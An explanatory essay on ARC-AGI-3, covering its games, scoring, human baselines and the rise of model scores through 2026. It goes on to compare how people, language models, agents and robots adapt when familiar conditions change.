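A grid puzzle gives the solver all its examples at once, but players of an unfamiliar game have to produce their own by trying things and watching what happens. The main test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was finishing most levels in fewer actions than the median person who finished them.

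### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of which anyone can play online. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models over the internet and another 55 for its offline contest. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

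The games have no text explaining what the keys do or how to win. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers also avoided letters, numbers and familiar signs such as green for "go". The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels add new rules or combine earlier rules.

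Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, list four rules from a public game called BP35. Pressing left moves the player's piece one cell if the way is clear, and does nothing if a solid block is there. When gravity points up, the piece rises into any clear cell above it. Clicking on a green support removes the support. An invented level with these rules might go like this:

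| Action | What happens | What the player can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Press left | The piece moves one cell left | The key controls this piece |
| Press left | Nothing | The grey block beside the piece is solid |
| Click the grey block | Nothing | Clicking does not remove grey blocks |
| Click the green cell above the piece | It vanishes and the piece rises | Green cells are supports, and gravity points up |
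| Press left | The piece moves under another green cell | The key works the same way here |
| Click that green cell | The piece rises to a red square and the level ends | The red square was the goal |

The player needed six actions. Someone who already knew the rules would have needed four, because the second and third actions only provided information.

### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

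level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Thinking and running code between moves do not lower the score. The designers squared the ratio because they considered 50% too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person.

The limit of 1.15 stops an agent from gaining too much by finding a shortcut on one level. The printed formula squares this limit, which allows a level score of 132%, but the text gives a maximum of 115%. The discrepancy affects only agents that beat the baseline, and no game's total can exceed 100%.

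Later levels count for more. The table shows a game with six levels and a baseline of 10 actions on each.

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 6 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The agent finishes five of the six levels but scores 5.06 out of 21, or 24%. Even with perfect efficiency on those five levels, it could score at most 15 out of 21, or 71%, because ARC Prize caps each game's score at the weighted share of levels completed.

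ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, to save money. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4%. But an agent stopped on level 3 also loses its chance to score on levels 4 to 6, which make up most of the total score.

### How well do people do?

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people at a test centre in San Francisco (the technical report gives 486). Participants earned about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they won. They saw each game only once and, like the models, were not told its rules.

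ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans" because, as with ARC-AGI-2, it included a game only if at least two people had won it. This doesn't mean that most people win. On the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 plays (42%), and in 15 of the games fewer than half of the players won. All ten players won the game r11l, but only two of 14 won BP35. The designers also made the public games easier than the hidden ones.

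The 42% figure may understate what people can do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20. The bonus gave people a reason to abandon a hard game and look for an easier one, and ARC Prize excluded only the sessions where players were obviously doing this. Many players also came close to winning. On BP35, four people cleared all but the last of the nine levels.

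ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median player because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the best scores. It also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that an otherwise excellent player could do poorly on one level and still get full marks.

In the earlier example of eight people who finished a game, the second-best took 25 actions and the middle two took 30 and 35. The old baseline would be 25. The new one would be 35, because ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players when the number of players is even. An agent that needs 35 actions would therefore score 100% instead of 51%. Real scores changed much less, by about half a percentage point.

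The median for each level includes only people who finished it. Three of the 14 people who played the game g50t finished its last level, so the "median" player for that level is the second-best of 14. The baseline therefore becomes stricter as more people drop out, and a typical person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

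### Objections to the comparison

The headline comparison when ARC-AGI-3 came out, 100% for people and under 1% for machines, used two different scales, as critics pointed out. The human figure was the share of games that somebody could win, while the machine figure was a squared measure of efficiency relative to one of the best players. The average person scored 48% on the machine scale, so people still had a large lead in March, though about half as large as the headline suggested.

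Critics also doubted that people who volunteer to solve puzzles are typical. ARC Prize recruited members of the public with a range of jobs and education levels, without selecting them for ability or telling them that the study was about AI. That answers part of the objection, but people who can spend 90 minutes at a San Francisco test centre on a weekday are not a random sample.

Critics also complain that squaring the ratio gives a slow success almost as low a score as a failure. This is deliberate, since a program can win some games by trying nearly everything. StochasticGoose, which won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen and then searched among those. In an interview by Tim Scarfe, its developers discuss why this approach failed once ARC Prize began to score action efficiency. The squared score measures efficient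 learning well, but it is a poor measure of how many levels an agent can eventually finish.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
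| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to R&D World, this figure covers the levels the model completed with the adapter at maximum reasoning effort, and the model used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. A statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes this as "effectively reaching human parity". This understates the result because the human baseline excludes everyone who failed the level.

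The December results come from Faisal, who also reports that Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56%. Its system had to run without internet access, so a system no longer needs the largest commercial models to learn these games.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The test is limited to games of this kind, but humans no longer lead on it.

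### Learning or memory?

The same model's scores differed by 37 points between two harnesses, which makes it unclear what the test measures. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, it found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids, while a game can last hundreds of moves.

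OpenAI then changed the setup to keep the reasoning and to have the system summarise old messages instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing, and with the adapter, which adds the hidden reasoning and compaction.

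The strongest evidence that memory matters comes from a run in which Astra's reasoning effort was set to "none". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness.

However, the article's title is an overstatement. In OpenAI's test, Sol also had its reasoning preserved and its history summarised, but it scored only 38.3%, on easier games. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so changing the model added 55 points. Changing the harness added about 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort. Constantin rightly warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because both the model and the harness differ.

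Memory is also part of learning in a game like this. A player who works out that green supports disappear when clicked, and then forgets it, has to discover it again. The people in ARC Prize's study kept their ordinary memories, whereas models in the standard harness lose their thoughts after each move and have to rely on their notes. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing models with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models with one another and for testing how well they choose what to write down.

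A harness can also give a model much more than memory. In an early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On the game BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the researchers had built their own knowledge of certain games into the harness, and it decided to keep such systems off its official leaderboard. The adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for the games, and it uses the same memory settings as OpenAI's ordinary products.

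As with the grid puzzles, developers could have trained their models on similar games even though the test games are hidden. ARC Prize suspects something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to their colour codes although the prompt did not mention them.

### Programs that predict the game

Some harnesses help a model write an executable world model, a program that predicts what each action will do. For BP35, part of the program might say that if the player presses left and the cell to the left is clear, the piece moves one cell left. The model writes and corrects the program much as other systems do for grid puzzles, but it checks the predictions against every move it has made. If two rules both fit, it can make another move in the game to find out which is right. Once the predictions match, the software uses the program to search for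 a series of moves that leads to the likely goal, then plays them. If the game does something unexpected, the model corrects the program and the search starts again.

Planning inside the program saves actions. With five keys, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible plans of eight moves. A computer can test them all without making a move in the game, so only the eight moves it finally plays would count toward its score. A person has to either imagine the consequences, which is difficult beyond a few moves, or try moves in the game, where each one counts.

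Liu and colleagues describe two harnesses of this kind, Schema and OPINE-World. A third, VISTA, stores the model's visual experience so that the model can look it up later. Such systems have nearly reached the maximum score on the public games, although these games are easier than the hidden ones and the systems' developers could study them. Astra did something similar without a specialised harness. ARC Prize observed that it wrote a game's rules as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the pieces.

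The games may not require a full world model. PRO-LONG, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, simply keeps a log of everything that has happened and lets the model search it with code. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Schema and another specialised harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as this method, with similar scores. Strands Agents built its product on the method, so it has an interest in the comparison.

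### What a machine run costs

The action count leaves out the cost of computing, which was considerable for Astra.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra finished games in fewer moves, and each move requires another request to the model. Better memory also saved money. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast.

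Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game across the 55 semi-private games. People attempted about nine games per session, so their basic pay came to roughly $14 per game. Since they won 42% of their plays on the public games, each win cost about $39, including the bonus. By this rough measure, Astra cost nine times as much as a person.

ARC Prize also compares Astra's price with the cost of powering a human brain, which gives a far larger gap. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $0.006. But Astra's price covers chips, staff and profit as well as power, so comparing it with people's pay makes more sense, even though that leaves out the cost of the test centre.

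### How people and models work out the rules

Action counts show how quickly someone learned a game but not how. A player who pushes an object repeatedly could be experimenting, following a plan or acting on a mistaken belief. Liu and colleagues therefore asked people to say everything they were thinking as they played the public games. An on-screen reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The researchers analysed 144 successful games by 64 people and collected 250 model runs, along with records of the models' reasoning where available. The table compares the human games with 119 successful model runs that used VISTA, Schema or OPINE-World.

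| | People | Models with a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a qualitative description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Runs with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Information-seeking actions without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking actions that test a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions that follow up a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
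| Information-seeking actions that combine these | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Wrong conclusions about rules later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
| Failed plans from which the player recovered | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |

A qualitative description captures roughly how something works but leaves out the details. In the game TU93, one person said an enemy followed the player's path. The person planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how many moves behind the player it was. A model playing the same game recorded an enemy's route as five row numbers and calculated that the enemy returned every eight moves.

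The person's rule was precise enough to act on and took little effort to work out. This suggests that people are good at ignoring details that don't matter yet. But the format may explain some of the difference. Models usually receive the grid as text, which makes exact positions easy to state, while people see a picture and have to describe it as they play. A model that has to write a program also needs exact numbers.

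Both groups also used analogies. One person thought an object in BP35 might be a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. A model compared another game to peg solitaire. Models recognised 7% to 11% of rules before seeing them operate, depending on the system, compared with 4% for people.

People seem much more willing than the models to try something just to see what happens. In the game LF52, one person said they didn't know what some new purple objects were, then clicked on them. This kind of open-ended exploration made up 40.6% of people's information-seeking actions and 10.7% of the models'. The difference is less certain than these figures suggest, because more than a third of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes, and some of these may have included open-ended exploration. If all of them did, the models'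 share would be 46.2%, slightly above people's.

People later abandoned 73% of their wrong conclusions about the rules, and models abandoned 76%. The models reached far more wrong conclusions, about five per run compared with one per ten human games. Liu and colleagues warn that this gap may reflect how each group expressed its thoughts, because models write their beliefs as definite claims while people often leave theirs unspoken. People also said more often that they didn't understand a rule, 79 times compared with 29 for the models.

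On average, the models with harnesses recognised a rule 24.4 actions after it first came into effect, compared with 90.8 for people. Once they had recognised all the main rules, the models took another 49.2 actions to finish a level, and people took 95.1. These figures probably exaggerate the models' lead, because people were told that a detailed commentary mattered more than speed, and someone may act on an insight before putting it into words. The second pair of figures also covers only the minority of levels on which the player was recorded as having recognised every main rule.

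The researchers chose successful human games, so the study can't show how often people fail to work out a game. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the classification, and human checks of small samples found it almost always correct, including in 97 of 100 judgements about when a player had recognised a rule.

### When the games become text

ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to make sense of a grid and discover the game's rules. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by rewriting five of the public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, cleared every level. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The medians were almost the same (24 for Gemini and 23 for people), so a few very long human attempts account for most of the difference in the averages.

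The human lead in steps had therefore disappeared, but it isn't clear that removing the picture was the reason. The rewritten games could not reproduce some of the spatial logic of the originals, so they may have been easier. The DiG-bench harness also preserved Gemini's reasoning between moves, unlike ARC Prize's official harness at the time. That could explain part of the improvement, although Sol still scored 38.3% on the original grids when its reasoning was preserved. Testing Gemini on the original grids with its reasoning preserved would help show how much of the difficulty was visual.

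The step counts also come from the best human play and the best Gemini run of each game, so they don't describe a typical player. Many of the human players were puzzle enthusiasts, and the instructions encouraged players to think carefully and take notes. They weren't rewarded for using fewer steps.

DiG-bench consists of 70 new text games with hidden rules and goals. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games have a "creative mode" in which players can experiment without using steps. On the levels that both people and Gemini completed, Gemini took 46 steps on average and people took 49, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison excludes levels Gemini failed, and Gemini won only 18 of the 70 games. When the researchers told it the rules, it won 69, so its main difficulty was discovering them.

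For each game, at least one person won on the first attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5, won 50 games, and eight models together won 57. Battleday and colleagues collected the human plays only to confirm that people could win the games, so the results don't show how often a typical person would win.

The 20 hardest games were still difficult for models in the summer of 2026, and the eight models together won nine of them. Opus 5 had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with a harness called Prime Agent, but on these 20 it did no better with Prime Agent than with the basic harness. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore did not guarantee success at harder kinds of discovery, though the tests ended in August, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

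## Who adjusts faster when familiar conditions change, and who keeps the old skill?

A player of an unfamiliar game starts with no habits, but most changes in daily life disrupt a habit that used to work. A commuter who has learned the quickest route, for example, has to take another when roadworks begin, but also needs to remember the old one for when they end.

Results are mixed on whether people or machines adapt better when familiar conditions change. Most of the language models in a 2025 experiment beat people at sorting cards by a rule that kept changing. In a 2026 experiment, people were better at realizing, after one mistake, that every answer had reversed.

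### How much should one surprise count?

Psychologists often describe learning from rewards with a single rule. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how good an option is, and updates it after each reward, r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The prediction error is r − V, and the learning rate, α, is the share of that error the learner corrects. If V is 0.5 and the reward is 1, a learner with an α of 0.1 raises V to 0.55, and one with an α of 0.5 raises it to 0.75.

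Suppose an option gave a reward of 1 on 80% of trials and now gives it on only 20%. If the learner keeps trying the option, its expected estimate of the average reward after n more trials is 0.2 + 0.6 × (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the learning rate.

| Trials since the change | Expected estimate, α = 0.1 | Expected estimate, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
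| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The expected estimate takes seven trials to fall below 0.5 at the lower learning rate and two at the higher one. But the faster learner also reacts more to chance failures. While the option still succeeds 80% of the time, a single failure cuts that learner's estimate from 0.8 to 0.4. The slower learner would need five failures in a row to drop from 0.8 to below 0.5, and the chance of that in any five trials is about one in 3,000.

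The best learning rate depends on why surprises happen. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, explain that a surprise should count for more when the underlying odds keep changing (volatility) and for less when outcomes are random (noise). A single surprise looks the same in both cases, so the learner needs a longer history to tell them apart.

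When the correct choice is always rewarded, the best response to an unrewarded choice is to switch at once. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) compared people and macaques on a task like this. People switched after 96% of their unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%.

People also adjust their learning rate when outcomes are uncertain. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct each time. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the people had the volatile phase first.

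Each rectangle also showed how many points it would give, so the more likely colour was not always the better choice. If blue had a 75% chance of giving 20 points and green a 25% chance of giving 80, blue would give 15 points on average and green 20. The researchers accounted for the points when they estimated each person's learning rate from their choices.

People gave new outcomes more weight in the volatile phase than in the stable one. Behrens and colleagues compared them with a program that makes the best possible use of past outcomes by estimating both the current odds and how often the odds change. When blue's chance dropped to 20% after the stable phase, the program's estimates were still inconclusive 15 trials later about whether the odds had changed. After another 25 trials, it had settled on the new odds, and its estimate of how often the odds change had risen, so it would react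 faster to the next change. People's average learning rates were within one standard error of the program's in both phases.

Later experiments only partly support this. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate rose from 0.39 with no volatility to 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high. But *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* found that adolescents and adults had lower learning rates in volatile conditions when foraging for rewards. They made more random choices instead, which helped them collect more rewards. Random choices can also reveal that another option has improved.

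### Language models when the rules change

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task tests whether someone can drop a rule that has stopped working. The player matches each item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out from feedback which of the three is the current rule. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which the rule changed without notice after eight correct answers in a row. Over 64 rounds, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all got more matches right than 120 students. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the students.

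The four winning models made more errors by sticking to the old rule than errors of other kinds, while people showed the opposite pattern. This may mean that the models made few careless mistakes rather than that they were rigid, because the rule changes without warning and even a perfect player sticks to the old one once after each change. The models also had a memory advantage, since their prompt listed all their earlier choices and results, while people had to remember theirs.

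People did better than large language models in an experiment by Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. On each trial, the player saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answered "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $5 or $25 in the game, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words reversed without warning.

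After a reversal, a player who learns each word separately will make about four mistakes, one per word, while a player who infers that everything has reversed will make only one. The first answer to a different word after the initial mistake therefore shows which kind of learning is taking place. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if the player got this answer right significantly more often than chance.

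In sessions that showed inference, accuracy was close to zero on the first trial after a reversal. On the next trial, it rose to over 90% for people and about 80% for open-weight models. But far fewer of the models' sessions showed inference than people's did. Inference was more common in larger models, and in commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in open ones. All of these models are at least a year old.

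The selection of participants makes the human lead look larger than it was. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions for accuracy below 80%, but did not apply this rule to the models. The correct answers reversed about every 23.5 trials, so someone who made four mistakes after each reversal would score 83%, and a few more mistakes would put them below 80%. The rule therefore probably removed many of the people who had not inferred the reversal. If none of the 17 had inferred it, including them would lower the human rate by almost a third.

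Fine-tuning the open models on similar sequences with different words raised the share of their sessions that showed inference from 16.2% to 76.1%.

Zeng and Wang also trained a simple classifier to read which set of answers applied from a model's internal activity for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. It was right 85% of the time in sessions with inference and 75% in the rest. So in sessions with inference, the models' activity represented the current set of answers more similarly across words, which would let a model use a mistake on one word to correct its answers to the others. When the researchers trained models only to arrange their activity more consistently, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. This is better evidence that the arrangement matters than the classifier's results alone.

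### Failing to check the alternatives

A learner that always chooses the same option will not detect when another becomes better. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave models 100 choices between two options that were equally likely to give a reward. On average, both people and DeepSeek chose each option about half the time, but the spread around that average was 0.18 for people and 0.45 for DeepSeek. The maximum spread of 0.50 would mean that every run stuck to a single option, so most DeepSeek runs must have been very one-sided.

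The models almost always chose the first option on the first trial, and an early reward then made them more likely to stay with it. This did not reduce their rewards, because the options were equally good throughout. Staying would earn them less than switching if the other option improved halfway through, but the experiment did not test that.

Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, also has trouble with reversals. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) had it choose between two options whose rewards swapped once. On average it shifted only weakly away from the option that had stopped giving rewards, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

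This failure is surprising because Centaur's training data included a similar task with several reversals. One explanation is that predicting a person's next choice is easier than making a whole series of choices. People mostly repeat their choices, so a program that always predicts "the same as last time" will often be right. It will even predict most choices after a reversal, because it can copy the person's switch one trial late, but it would never switch if it had to make the choices itself.

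Switching helps only if the learner then picks something better. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players try to fill nets and can abandon one net for another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were about as reluctant as people to give up on a goal, but Qwen completed fewer goals, possibly because it was worse at choosing the best alternative afterward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose alternatives less efficiently than people and completed fewer goals.

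### When an agent's tools stop working

An AI agent can face a reversal when a service it relies on breaks. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested four models on scheduling tasks, with three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group could change up to three times during 90 turns. The agent received no warning of a change, but it could see when a tool failed.

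Ye's main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change. An agent that sent half of its calls to that group after each of two changes would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The first two columns of results below show how many tasks the models completed after the second change.

| Model | Completed, reliable group used before | Completed, newly reliable group | Score without advice | Score with advice |
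|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |

All four models did better when the change took them back to tools that had worked earlier. GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks but had one of the lowest scores, because it usually called unreliable tools alongside the reliable one. Such extra calls are harmless if they only check three calendars, but sending the same payment through three services could charge a customer three times.

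The advice was to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. People followed much the same strategy in the task where the right choice was always rewarded. With the advice, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, so it could follow the strategy but had not adopted it on its own. The advice hardly helped the two weakest models. No people took this test, so it does not show whether an office worker would have stopped using the broken tools sooner.

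### How people adjust their movements

Physical skills also have to change with conditions. In a standard laboratory task, a person moves a cursor to a target without seeing their hand. The experimenter then rotates the cursor's path by, say, 30 degrees, so a straight reach misses to one side. Over the next few dozen attempts, the person learns to reach in a different direction so that the cursor again goes almost straight to the target.

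The rule for learning from rewards also roughly describes this adjustment. The person corrects a share of each error. If that share is a fifth, the first reach misses by 30 degrees, the second by 24 and the third by 19. By the 11th, the error is about 3 degrees. If the experimenter now removes the rotation, the person misses by about 27 degrees in the opposite direction. This miss, called an after-effect, occurs even when people know that the rotation is gone, so at least part of the adjustment is not a deliberate choice of where to aim.

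Something similar happens when a robotic handle pushes a person's hand sideways as they reach. The hand's path bends at first, then gradually straightens. When the push stops, the path bends the other way.

People usually adjust faster the second time they meet the same rotation, even after their movements have returned to normal in between. The simple rule can't explain this, because once the correction is back to zero, it predicts the same slow improvement as before. People must therefore have kept something that no longer showed in their movements, such as a memory of where they had needed to aim.

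### Robots that infer what has changed

Some walking robots adjust to new conditions without changing the weights of their neural networks. Engineers first train a network to walk in simulation while varying the friction of the ground, the load on the robot and the strength of its motors. This network receives the true values of these conditions. A second network then learns to estimate a summary of those values from the robot's recent commands and movements. The true values aren't available on the real robot, so the first network uses the estimate.

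For example, if a foot slides further than commanded, the estimate shifts towards slippery ground and the robot changes its gait within a fraction of a second. This resembles in-context learning, because the recent movements serve the same purpose as examples in a language model's prompt. The method is less dependable for changes unlike those in the simulation, such as a missing foot.

A robot that estimates ground conditions only from its recent movements should show almost no after-effect when it returns from ice to dry ground. Once those movements all come from dry ground, it has lost its estimate for ice. For the same reason, it will adjust no faster the next time it is on ice, whereas a person who slips on the first icy morning of winter will probably walk more carefully on the second.

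Contests between robots and people have mostly tested skill under conditions the robot had prepared for. In 2023, an autonomous drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift had been trained for that particular track, but not to keep flying after a crash. The human pilots could do so if their drone still worked, and they could also cope better with a change in lighting.

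Table tennis requires more adjustment, since every opponent plays differently. A Google DeepMind robot from 2024 changed its choice of shots during a match based on what was working against that opponent. It won 13 of 29 matches, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. Both results are too old to show how good robots are in late 2026.

### Humanoid robots under seven shifts

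A more recent test is the benchmark *HUMANO* (2026), in which a simulated humanoid robot performs 100 tasks, such as picking up a bottle or pushing a chair. The Symbiosis Robotics Team trained six models on 50 demonstrations per task and tested them under normal conditions and seven kinds of shift. The table shows the success rates of the two best models, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

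| Condition | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 28.5% | 23.9% |
| Unfamiliar room | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Reworded instruction | 26.9% | 23.0% |
| Different lighting | 24.7% | 20.1% |
| Five irrelevant objects nearby | 21.8% | 21.1% |
| Different starting position | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| Turned head camera | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Blurred camera image | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Average of the seven shifts | 20.0% | 17.8% |

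Both models failed most of the time even without a shift, so unfamiliar conditions explain only some of their failures. An unfamiliar room made little or no difference, perhaps because the training already included many rooms. Turning the camera, the closest of the seven shifts to the rotated cursor, cut GR00T's success rate by more than half. But the models had fixed weights and no practice with the turned camera, so this result measures robustness rather than the adaptation measured in the cursor experiments.

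The main results include no human score. People controlled the simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment, but only to produce the demonstrations. The team does not report how often these people failed and did not test them under the shifts. The benchmark therefore shows that current robot models are fragile, but not how large the human lead is. A fair test might have people control the same robot through the same blurred or turned camera.

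More training on HUMANO's own tasks helped under both normal and shifted conditions. On the ten basic tasks, GR00T's success rate rose from 21.6% to 54.4% under normal conditions and from 15.7% to 41.4% under shifted ones. Its success rate under shift was about three quarters of its normal rate both before and after the extra training, so most of the gain under shift came from general improvement at the tasks.

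Moving from simulation to a real robot is a further shift. On four tasks, GR00T succeeded in 72.5% of simulated attempts and 45% of real ones, although there were only ten real attempts at each task. In *DexRoam*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raised GR00T's average success on five real tasks from 29% to 56% by adding recordings of people doing them. They had to stretch the recordings in time because people finished the tasks faster and in fewer steps than the robot.

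### Why new training can erase an old skill

A network with two weights shows how fine-tuning can damage older skills. It multiplies its two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. In the old task, the inputs (1, 1) should give 1. In the new task, (1, 0) should give −1.

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Old task (should be 1) | New task (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old task only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
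| Old task, then new task | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Both tasks mixed | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The second input is 0 in the new task, so training on it changes only w₁. The network learns the new task but loses its ability to do the old one, and because no old examples appear in training, the training error doesn't reflect the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The network can do both tasks, since the weights in the last row solve them perfectly. Training on a mix of old and new examples finds those weights because each old example pushes w₂ up to compensate for the change in w₁.

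Training on a mix of tasks does not always remove the interference between them. In HUMANO, GR00T averaged 40.4% on the ten basic tasks when a separate copy was trained for each one, but 21.6% when a single copy was trained on all ten with the same demonstrations. The single copy did worse on eight of the tasks and better only on kicking a ball.

### Blocked and mixed practice

People can learn well by practising one task at a time, the order that causes neural networks the most trouble. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) had people sort pictures of trees by two different rules, learned by trial and error. A blocked group practised each rule for a long period, while a mixed group switched between the rules throughout. The blocked group did better on a final test in which the rules alternated at random, even though the mixed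 group had practised that way. Standard networks given the same tasks forgot the first rule when trained in blocks and did better with mixed examples.

The same thing happened with stories. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories one sentence at a time and chose which of two events would come next. Stories set in the "Jungle Brew House" followed one pattern and those in the "Deep Ocean Cafe" another, but nobody told the readers that location mattered. According to *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023), people who had read the stories in blocks by location predicted events much better afterwards, while a standard network did better with mixed stories.

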